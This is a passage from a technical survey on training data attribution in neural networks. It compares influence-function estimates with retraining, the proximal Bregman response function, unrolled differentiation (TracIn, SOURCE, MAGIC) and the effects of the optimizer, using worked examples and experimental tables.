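Epifano and colleagues blame the test itself for at least some of the disagreement. The rank correlation was about 0.85 in two of their examples, although the estimates followed the actual changes closely apart from scale in one and deviated widely in the other. During retraining, the query's loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on the digits, which suggests that the network trained on the digits had left its original minimum. They conclude that a flawed test is not evidence that influence scores are inaccurate, but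 such a test can't support their accuracy either.

### Noise in retraining without one example

Training can amplify very small differences. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites two studies in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to vastly different networks. Deleting an example is also a small change, so even if the runs with and without it use the same initial weights and batch order, the difference between them may not reflect what the model learned from the example.

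Wang and colleagues argue that influence estimates should be compared with the effect of a deletion averaged over the randomness in training. Statisticians would call this the average treatment effect of removing the example. Estimating it can take many runs. Suppose the noise in each measured loss change has ten times the standard deviation of the true effects across training examples. By the same formula as for the linear datamodeling score (LDS), even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only 0.10 with measurements from a single run per example. Averaging 50 runs per example would raise this to 0.58, and averaging 1,000 would raise it to 0.95.

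A correlation near zero can come from a useless estimate or from a noisy test of a good one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues favor the second explanation for many of the reported failures. They find that common attribution methods can approximate how deleting one example changes the distribution of trained models, but that detecting such a small change takes many training runs.

*LoRIF* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. They then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen sequence. They did all this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. After they averaged over seeds, the mean Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss across 487 queries was 0.36 for LoGra and 0.40 for LoRIF.

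Both correlations are clearly above zero, and because the deleted sequences were a random sample, the result is not limited to the highest-scoring ones. Some noise probably remains even after 50 seeds, so the correlation with the true average effect may be higher. But the training set was tiny, which gives each sequence about a thousand times the weight of an image in ImageNet. The effect of deleting one example from a realistic training set would be much harder to measure.

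Deleting groups produces larger effects. *LoRIF* reports a second experiment with 232,585 sequences and ten queries. Removing the 1% of sequences with the highest LoRIF scores raised the average perplexity on the queries by 2.87, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token. Removing the 1% with the lowest scores reduced it by 0.68. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

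Averaging over runs also hides how a training point affects the variation between runs. In a regression with one input, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the point with the largest effect on the distribution of predictions shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the average. They also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would reduce variation between runs, and confirmed the reduction by retraining. A researcher who wants repeatable training may care more about these examples than about those that shift the average.

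### Five differences between retraining and the estimate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* offers a different explanation: the formula approximates something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues go from retraining to the formula in five steps and measure the difference each step makes.

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 illustrates all five. The loss on the full data has its minimum at 5, but suppose training stops early, at θₛ = 4. We then delete observation 9 and use damping of λ = 0.5.

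The first difference is between a cold start and a warm start. In the example, both reach the new minimum at 3 because it is the only minimum. In an over-parameterised network, they can end at different minima, as they did in the regression with two weights. The influence formula corresponds more naturally to the warm start.

Damping causes the second difference, the proximity gap. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² to the loss that remains after the deletion adds λI to the matrix of second derivatives. For a converged model, the damped influence formula is therefore the derivative of the solution to this penalized problem. Damping thus acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, and in the example it changes the answer from 3 to 3.43. Stopping the retraining early has a similar effect for quadratic losses, because gradient descent moves little along flat directions in a limited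 number of steps.

The third difference arises when the original training stopped before convergence. Further training then changes the model even if we delete nothing. In the example, it would move θ from 4 to 5 on the full data and from 4 to 3 without the 9. The movement on the full data has nothing to do with the deleted point, so Bae and colleagues remove it by replacing the training loss with one for which θₛ is already optimal. The solution to this new problem is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is 2.57 in the example.

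The last two differences are errors in approximating the PBRF. Linearization error comes from extrapolating the derivative to a full deletion, and this extrapolation gives 2.89. Solver error comes from solving the linear system inexactly. LiSSA with a scaling factor of 0.5, stopped after one update, gives 2.96.

| Quantity | Value of θ | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining without 9 | 3.00 | – |
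| Warm-start retraining | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Warm start with proximity penalty | 3.43 | 0.43 |
| PBRF | 2.57 | −0.86 |
| Linearized PBRF | 2.89 | 0.32 |
| Influence estimate from LiSSA | 2.96 | 0.07 |

Here the final estimate is close to the result of retraining only because differences in opposite directions happen to cancel. The total disagreement is at most the sum of the sizes of these differences, and it can be much smaller.

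### The proximal Bregman response function

To find the PBRF for deleting z, we minimize

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where f(xᵢ, θ) is the network's output on the i-th training input.

The first term keeps the model's predictions close to those it already makes. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, defined for outputs y and yₛ as

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ),

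where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. It measures how far the loss at y lies above its tangent at yₛ. For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the two predictions. For classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The true label drops out in both cases, so the model in effect trains on its own earlier predictions.

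Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. Raising this to 0.9 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.223 to 0.105, but it would raise the divergence from 0 to 0.044. Lowering the probability to 0.7 instead would raise the divergence to 0.026. The first term therefore penalizes better predictions as well as worse ones, which removes the effect of further training.

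The second term subtracts the deleted example's loss, so minimizing the objective pushes that loss up. The third term is the proximity penalty from damping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the divergence and the penalty are never negative and are both zero at the trained parameters. Without the second term, the trained parameters would therefore minimize the objective exactly, even if training had stopped early.

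We can now compare this objective with the influence formula. Differentiating the divergence twice gives JᵀH_yJ for each example, plus a term proportional to ∇ℓᵢ(y) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ). That difference is zero at θₛ, so the average is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The penalty adds λI. The derivative of the solution with respect to the weight removed from z is then

(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z).

This is the damped influence formula that most implementations for large networks try to compute. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats it as the exact influence for the PBRF instead of an approximation to leave-one-out retraining. Dropping the negative curvature and adding damping are correct for the PBRF, although they looked like compromises when the target was retraining.

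*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses the PBRF as the target for groups of examples, but the linear estimate gets worse as groups grow. When Bae and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the training data, the linearization error rose sharply.

### Measuring the five differences

Bae and colleagues measured each difference on models that ranged from logistic regression to a small language model. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and optimized every objective for half the original number of epochs. The cold-start runs first repeated the original training. For some of the tasks, the table shows the average distance between the models' outputs before and after each step.

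| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, pictures of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
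| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three columns account for nearly all the disagreement. Linearization and solver errors were largest for the transformer, and even there they together made up only about 5% of the total.

The correlations with changes in test loss follow the same pattern. For logistic regression, the influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with leave-one-out retraining. For a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, the correlation was 0.03 with retraining but 0.97 with the PBRF.

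A separate comparison covered five architectures, each trained on a tenth of the handwritten digits. Each number is the correlation between the influence estimates and the quantity on the left.

| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Cold-start retraining, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
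| Warm-start retraining, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm-start retraining, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, the correlation between unrelated quantities falls outside ±0.44 about 5% of the time. Most of the correlations with retraining are within that range, while every correlation with the PBRF is outside it. The gap between LeNet's two PBRF correlations suggests that a few large effects dominate the Pearson correlation and that the estimates rank the remaining examples less well.

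### Does the PBRF explain the disagreement?

The high correlations with the PBRF are not very surprising, because its derivative equals the influence formula by construction. Both start from the same weights, use the same damping and have the same curvature at the trained model. The experiment therefore tests only whether the solver works and whether a linear approximation is accurate for a change as small as one example's weight. The results confirm that both are usually true, but they don't show that the PBRF is a useful quantity to estimate.

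The PBRF also depends on λ, so each choice of damping gives a different target. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. If λ were so large that the parameters barely moved, the estimates would match the PBRF almost perfectly, but both would reduce to a comparison of gradients.

An experiment that keeps the ordinary training loss provides better evidence. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the learned parameters, once on all the data and once without the chosen example. They added the difference between the two resulting sets of parameters to the original parameters and measured the test loss at that point. Taking the difference removes the effect of longer training without using the Bregman divergence.

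| Data | One warm-start run | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Building energy use | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

These are Pearson correlations with influence estimates from the full Hessian. Subtracting the control run improved the agreement on every dataset, so further training accounted for much of the earlier mismatch. This supports the non-convergence part of the explanation, but it does not show that the estimates predict the result of retraining from scratch.

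The two groups disagree about whether it matters if retraining starts from scratch or from the learned weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi found that both starting points led to similar parameters and similar correlations with the influence estimates. Bae and colleagues found that the choice of starting point was one of the largest sources of disagreement between the estimates and retraining. They point out that earlier tests had reduced the gap by using strong weight decay or by training to convergence, and weight decay reduced all five differences in their own experiments. The starting point may therefore make little difference only under such conditions.

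Two networks can produce different outputs for reasons unrelated to the deleted example, and the warm-start gap between individual runs includes that variation. The gap can therefore be large even when the estimates predict the average effect over many cold starts reasonably well, as the results for GPT-2 small suggest. The PBRF and noise may both contribute to some failures, and separating the two explanations requires averaging over many runs.

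The groups also disagree about depth. Bae and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 15 layers on the digits and found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five differences. But they measured the distance between outputs, whereas Basu, Pope and Feizi measured how well the estimates ranked the most influential points, and the ranking can get worse even if the average distance stays the same. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error, which fits the finding that wide networks behave almost linearly. So if the lower correlations in the wide Iris networks are not due to chance, they must have a cause other than linearization error.

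Solver errors may not always be small either. Bae and colleagues tuned LiSSA's scaling factor for each model and ran it for 5,000 or 10,000 steps. Wang and colleagues' gains from ASTRA suggest that a poor curvature approximation can add to the disagreement even when the solver errors in the table are tiny.

### Which uses need a retraining counterfactual

If influence scores do not reliably approximate the effect of deleting an example and retraining, how they help depends on the application.

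Rubinstein and Hopkins list statistical methods that need the actual effect of leaving data out, including the jackknife, cross-validation and the bootstrap, which estimate uncertainty or a model's error on new data. The PBRF can fail badly as a substitute for retraining in cross-validation. In the regression with two weights, the PBRF gives a loss of 0 on the deleted observation, whereas a cold-start fit gives 2. If cross-validation used the PBRF, an over-parameterised model that fits every training example exactly would appear to make no errors.

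Choosing data for a new training run also requires predicting what retraining will do. A developer usually adds or removes many examples at once and cares about the average result, so the LDS and experiments that remove groups of examples are more relevant than the PBRF. In both cases, a useful ranking may be enough even if the estimated effect sizes are wrong.

Paying people for their data, or blaming a source for a model's behavior, involves a claim about what the model would have been like without that data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that attribution errors could lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame or the removal of data that was not responsible. High agreement with the PBRF does not reduce this risk, because the PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from the data in question.

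Ranking examples by influence can save work in finding wrong labels whether or not the ranking matches the effect of retraining, because a person can check each suggestion. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a set of handwritten digits, then ranked all the examples by self-influence under the PBRF. Checking the top 20% of the ranking found more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence estimates also did much better than checking at random.

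Someone who downloads a finished model may be unable to retrain it. For this case, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue for measuring how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than how much the example contributed during training. They continue training from the final weights with and without the example, subtract the two results, and average over random batch orders. Apart from the averaging, this resembles the two-run comparison above.

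The PBRF differs from the result of further training. In the example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the model stopped at 4. Further training to convergence reaches 5 with all three numbers and 3 when the 9 is removed, so the measured effect of removal is −2. The PBRF without damping gives 1.5, a change of −2.5 from the stopped model. This change is larger in size because the 9 has a residual of 5 at the stopped model but 4 at the minimum for all three numbers.

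Wei and colleagues derive a version of the influence formula that corrects for this. If Δ is the predicted parameter change from further training on all the data, the estimated effect of a deletion is

(1/n)(H + λI)⁻¹[∇L(z) + ∇²L(z)Δ].

The extra term, which the usual formula leaves out, estimates what the gradient would be after further training. In the example without damping, Δ is 1 and the bracket changes from −5 to −4, so the estimate is −4/3, the same as for a model that had converged. When Wei and colleagues compared existing methods with further training, the usual influence estimates never matched the best accuracy of plain gradient similarity, but they lost less accuracy as training continued.

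Researchers can also use influence scores to choose which training examples to test. A researcher who suspects that certain examples cause a behavior can remove or rewrite them, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random examples. The evidence for causation then comes from the retrained models, and an inaccurate score leads to some wasted runs or a missed example.

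## Differentiating through the training run

The influence formula uses only the final parameters, even though the starting weights, learning rate, batch order and number of steps all affect what those parameters are. Unrolled differentiation computes influence by differentiating through every update of the training run. It gives the derivative of the parameters that training produces, whether or not they lie at a minimum.

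### The response recursion

Suppose we train by gradient descent with learning rate η and put extra weight ε on the example z. Each step is

θ ← θ − η[∇L̄(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ)],

where L̄ is the average training loss. Let r be the response to downweighting z, which is minus the derivative of θ with respect to ε. Differentiating the update at ε = 0 gives

r ← (I − ηH)r + η∇L(z, θ),

with H and the gradient taken at the current θ. The recursion starts at r = 0 because the initial weights do not depend on ε. After the last step, r/n is the predicted change in the parameters from deleting z.

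The last term is the direct effect of reducing z's weight in a single step, which then moves less far down z's gradient. Each later step multiplies the existing difference by I − ηH. Along a direction with curvature h, this factor is 1 − ηh, so the difference shrinks where the loss curves upward and grows where it curves downward. If training settles at a minimum with an invertible Hessian, r stops changing once Hr = ∇L(z), and r/n is then the ordinary deletion estimate.

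With random batches of B examples, H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The last term is multiplied by n/B at steps whose batch contains z and is absent at other steps.

For one parameter with constant curvature, a constant gradient of 1 and η = 0.1, the recursion gives:

| Curvature | Response after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
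| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 95.2 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 | undefined |
| −0.1 | 1.05 | 17.0 | 210,000 | −10 |

After 100 steps, the response has almost reached its limit at a curvature of 0.5 but only 1% of its limit at 0.001. In that flatter direction, the response is close to 10, the number of steps times the learning rate, which is also the response at zero curvature. Short training therefore acts like damping. With λ = 1/(100 × 0.1) = 0.1, the damped formula gives 1.67 at a curvature of 0.5 and 9.90 at 0.001, while the responses after 100 steps are 1.99 and 9.95.

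When H and the gradient are constant, the recursion is the same as the LiSSA update with η as the scaling factor. Stopping LiSSA early causes an error because its target is H⁻¹v. Here the smaller value is correct because training itself stopped at that point.

In the last row, the response grows by about 1% per step. The influence formula gives −10 because it describes how the stationary point moves, but gradient descent is moving away from that point.

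### Forward and backward calculation

One can update r alongside the parameters while the model trains. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that this takes time proportional to the length of training and constant memory, since each step needs only one Hessian-vector product and the previous r. The final r works for any query, but each training example needs its own r.

To score all the training examples for one query, it is better to work backward. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, did this for neural networks with a method they call SGD-influence:

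1. During training, store the parameters, the learning rate and the batch at every step.
2. Set u to the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters.
3. Go through the steps in reverse. At each step, add (η/B)uᵀ∇L(z) to the score of every example z in the batch, then replace u with u − ηHu.

Each example's final score is the predicted change in the query's loss from leaving that example out. The drawback is the storage needed for the parameters from every step, which comes to 400 gigabytes for a network with a million parameters and 100,000 training steps. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

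Hara and colleagues also bound the error of the linear estimate. When the loss is strongly convex, the bound shrinks as training continues after the example's last use. When the loss is not convex and the learning rate is proportional to 1/√T for a run of T steps, the bound can grow exponentially in √T.

### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn avoids the Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fall in a query's loss over the whole training run. If each step uses one training example, one can assign the change in the query's loss at that step to that example. The examples' scores then add up exactly to the total fall in loss.

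For a small learning rate, the fall at one step is about η∇L(query)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over the steps that use z. The practical version, TracInCP, adds them up over a few saved checkpoints:

Σ ηᵢ ∇L(query, θᵢ)ᵀ∇L(z, θᵢ).

Dividing up the observed fall in loss among training examples is different from predicting what would happen without one of them. Suppose θ starts at 0, the loss is ½(z − θ)² and the learning rate is 0.5. A step on the observation 2 moves θ to 1, and a step on the observation 4 then moves it to 2.5. For a query of 4, the loss falls from 8 to 4.5 and then to 1.125, so the observation 2 gets a score of 3.5, the fall during its step. If we skip that step, the step on the 4 moves θ from 0 to 2, and the query's loss ends at 2. Leaving out the observation 2 raises the final loss by only 0.875, because the later step makes up most of the difference.

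Schioppa and colleagues trace this discrepancy to a missing term. TracIn's derivation in effect drops −ηHr from the recursion, so r only accumulates gradients. In the table above, it would give 10 after 100 steps at every curvature, which is far too large at a curvature of 0.5 and too small at −0.1. Dropping the term also means that a gradient contribution counts the same whether it came early or late in training.

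Pruthi and colleagues consider the effect of deletion the wrong target when the data contain near-copies, because deleting only one may change nothing. TracIn instead gives each copy a share of the credit. This is a reasonable way to describe how the loss fell, but predicting the result of retraining still requires the term TracIn omits.

TracIn's approximation of each step's effect was accurate in experiments. For a network with 240,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. Another experiment tested whether self-influence could find wrong labels in CIFAR-10, after 10% of the labels were changed to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. Checking the top 20% of TracIn's ranking found more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both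 scores were computed for the last layer only, so the test does not compare influence across the whole network.

Different mislabeled examples scored high at different checkpoints. More mislabeled deer and frogs had high scores at an early checkpoint, and more mislabeled trucks did at a later one. The researchers suggest that the network learned the classes at different times. Someone who uses only the final checkpoint can miss examples that mattered earlier, when their gradients were larger.

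### Diverging runs and fading influence

The missing Hessian term also determines how quickly two training runs separate. Schioppa and colleagues compare a run on the original loss with one on a slightly reweighted loss, using the same starting weights and batches. Let s be the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They assume that the gradients of the two losses differ by at most Cε and that A limits how fast the losses and their gradients change with θ. The distance between the final parameters is then at most

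Cεs(1 + exp(2As)).

With A = 10, the exponential is about 7 at s = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at s = 1. This loose bound would not matter if real runs stayed close together, so the researchers measured the distance between them. They continued training partly trained models with and without extra weight on 16 training examples. The models were BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

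In both models, the distance grew exponentially with s, quickly at first and then more slowly. During the slower phase, BERT's growth rate was between 30 and 130, depending on the extra weight. At a rate of 30, the distance grows tenfold each time s increases by 0.077.

They then tested how long influence scores remain useful. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, computed the scores at a checkpoint, and continued training with slightly less weight on one training example at a time. For BERT, the scores correlated strongly with the actual changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and fluctuated around zero. The ResNet's correlation was never as high and declined steadily. A vision transformer's correlation also started high and then faded.

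Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited amount of further training. They therefore used influence scores to correct wrong predictions with at most 50 fine-tuning steps. One method relabels the examples that most support the wrong prediction with the test example's correct label, then fine-tunes on them. For BERT, this worked much better than relabeling random examples, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2%.

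The fading experiment does not show that every derivative becomes useless as training continues. A linear prediction can stay accurate even when the difference between runs grows exponentially. In the last row of the scalar table, the difference becomes very large, but the derivative predicts it exactly because every update is linear in θ. Predictions fail when the runs move far enough apart to encounter different gradients and curvature. Some of the fading may also have occurred because the scores came from the starting checkpoint and did not include the later steps.

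### Approximating a run with a few segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, a method that follows the run without storing every step. It divides training into segments and treats the average Hessian and gradient as constant within each one. Suppose a segment has K steps with an average learning rate η. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, it multiplies the example's gradient by

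(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

This is a smooth version of the scalar recursion. It approaches 1/σ when the curvature is large and ηK when the curvature is near zero. The damped multiplier 1/(σ + λ) behaves similarly if λ = 1/(ηK), so researchers can use the length of training to estimate a suitable λ instead of choosing it by hand. SOURCE with one segment is approximately the usual damped influence formula, with averages in place of the final Hessian and gradient.

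Each later segment multiplies the existing response along a direction with curvature σ by exp(−ηKσ). If a second stage of training has ηK = 10, only 0.7% of an earlier example's effect remains along a direction with curvature 0.5, but 99% remains along one with curvature 0.001. The ordinary formula cannot capture this difference because it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the two stages' data combined.

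The experiments used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as ordinary influence with EK-FAC, or three times if one averages the parameters within each segment first. The Gauss-Newton matrix underlying EK-FAC has no negative eigenvalues, which would make the exponentials grow.

With a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence on tasks ranging from small regressions to GPT-2. Two of the tests were designed to violate the assumptions of the ordinary formula:

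- In one, the researchers trained networks for only three epochs on data with corrupted targets or wrong labels. TracIn did better than ordinary influence there, although it had done worse on converged models, and SOURCE did best.
- In the other, they trained a network on some versions of a dataset, such as digits rotated by four different angles, and then on another version. They asked how the first stage affected predictions on data from the second. SOURCE applied to one model usually did better than the other methods averaged over ten.

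All the methods did much worse when the researchers removed a single example. SOURCE also averages over possible batch orders, so it is not designed to explain the peculiarities of one run.

### Exact derivatives for one model

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deliberately include those peculiarities. They fix the initial weights, the batch order and every other source of randomness, so that the training data alone determine the model. They ask how this model would have differed if the data had been different, a problem they call single-model attribution. Retraining with the same random choices adds no seed noise, so a perfect method could have an LDS of 1.

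MAGIC computes the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example. Like Hara and colleagues' method, it works backward through the updates, but it includes the optimizer's internal state as well as the parameters. An algorithm called REPLAY reconstructs earlier states when they are needed, so the number held in memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

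MAGIC was tested by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, it had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions by training small added matrices, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had nearly the right size, while those of the other methods were off by orders of magnitude.

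This is strong evidence that a derivative can predict the effect of removing data from a deep network, even after a complete training run. The gap between the methods is harder to interpret, because TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average effect over many runs, whereas the test measured effects in one specific run. Their low scores here are therefore not comparable to an LDS that averages over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over seeds can estimate the average effect too.

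MAGIC's scores fell as the share of removed data increased, most clearly at 20%. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its prediction is still a linear extrapolation. So unrolling does not solve the problem in the regression with two weights, where the response to downweighting the second observation also goes to zero after long training.

#### The smoothness condition

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly constant as the weights change. Suppose changing an example's weight by c changes the query's loss by

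c + 0.01 sin(1000c),

where c = −1 means removing the example. The slope at c = 0 is 11, so the linear prediction for removal is −11, but the actual change is −1.01. The small, rapid oscillation hardly affects the loss but dominates the derivative.

Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One can often find a smooth variant, but that may take some work. A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initial weights. MAGIC then does not score the effect of data during those first steps.

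#### Many queries

Each query with MAGIC requires a separate backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. One CIFAR-10 query took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC take about as long for many queries as for one, whereas 1,000 queries with MAGIC take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

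Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. They arrange the influences in a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the matrix's rows. They compute a limited number of such sums and approximate each row by the closest combination of the results. Finding these combinations takes one additional forward pass per backward pass.

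The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the training data. SPELL, one of the paper's two methods, chooses the sums to maximize the LDS.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, each for one query | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50, with SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
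| 100, with SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, one for every query | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the backward passes, SPELL achieves less than 40% of the full method's score. It is useful for rough comparisons across many queries, but someone who needs accurate predictions for 50 particular queries should run the 50 backward passes for those queries.

The other method, MAGE, minimizes the squared error in the matrix. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.34. Squared error gives most weight to queries with large influences, whereas the LDS counts every query equally. A method can therefore reconstruct the matrix well overall and still predict poorly for many queries.

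### Changes in the distribution of trained models

Training with random initial weights and batches draws a model from a distribution that depends on the data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the distributional influence of an example as the difference between the distributions with and without it. One can measure this difference by the change in the average or variance of the output, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the outputs to turn one distribution into the other. The LDS corresponds to the average.

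To estimate distributional influence, one trains several models with different seeds and adds each model's own r/n to its parameters. The shifted models approximate a sample from the distribution of models trained without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by removing a fixed group of training examples from the data for a network that predicts concrete strength. The outputs the method predicted were closer to those of retrained models than the original outputs were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

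This approach requires a response for every run, and unrolling takes a lot of computation. Their convergence theorem justifies replacing the unrolled response with the influence formula after long training, apart from a component in the flat directions, and it does not assume convexity. Besides the conditions on the flat directions and nonzero eigenvalues, the theorem assumes that:

- the average loss has bounded second derivatives, and these and the example's gradient are bounded and do not change too abruptly;
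- the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum;
- the parameters and the response stay bounded;
- the parameters approach a local minimum rather than a saddle point, where the response would diverge;
- near the minima, following the gradient in infinitely small steps converges quickly and uniformly.

In linear models such as logistic regression, the response has no component in the flat directions, because each example's gradient is a multiple of its inputs and the training data give the loss curvature along those inputs.

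The condition on the learning rates excludes a constant rate but allows schedules that converge extremely slowly. A rate of 1/t at step t satisfies it, but along a direction with curvature 0.001, the response would then need about 10¹³⁰¹ steps to reach 95% of its limit. A rate of 1/t^0.6 also satisfies it, and the response would then need about 50 million steps. The theorem therefore does not show that a particular network has trained for long enough.

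Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence formula without following individual training steps. They model the trained parameters as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution, with density proportional to exp(−βL̄(θ)), which concentrates on the global minima of L̄ as β grows. They then look for the smooth rule that, by shifting every model slightly, best reproduces the distribution for the reweighted loss. In the limit of large β and small weight changes, no rule does better than one that equals the influence formula at the minima.

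This result requires the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum. A network that can fit every training example perfectly under squared error meets this requirement, because every example's loss is zero at each global minimum. But each example's gradient is also zero there, so the formula predicts no change.

### Optimizer, learning rate and length of training

Any error in describing the updates carries through to the final response. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer was a major source of such errors. Most unrolling methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers commonly train networks with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and divides each parameter's step by the square root of an average of its squared gradients. Removing an example therefore changes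 later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters, and the division makes the effect nonlinear.

Deng and colleagues derived a version of the recursion that includes the averages. For models trained with AdamW, they left an example out of a single update, completed the rest of the run and measured the change in loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

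| Model and data | Learning rate | Recursion for plain SGD | Recursion for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

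Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but a high learning rate could still make the estimates nearly useless. On the digits, most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation of the parameter change, and little came from numerical noise or higher-order effects. The approximation error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps after the removal. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' bound on the divergence, which depends on the sum of the learning rates.

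Lowering the learning rate has a drawback because it also changes how much the model learns in a given number of steps. To choose training data, Deng and colleagues instead select examples during training by estimating each one's effect only a few steps ahead. This often worked as well as or better than selecting all the data in advance with scores computed over the full run, because the longer calculation accumulates more error.

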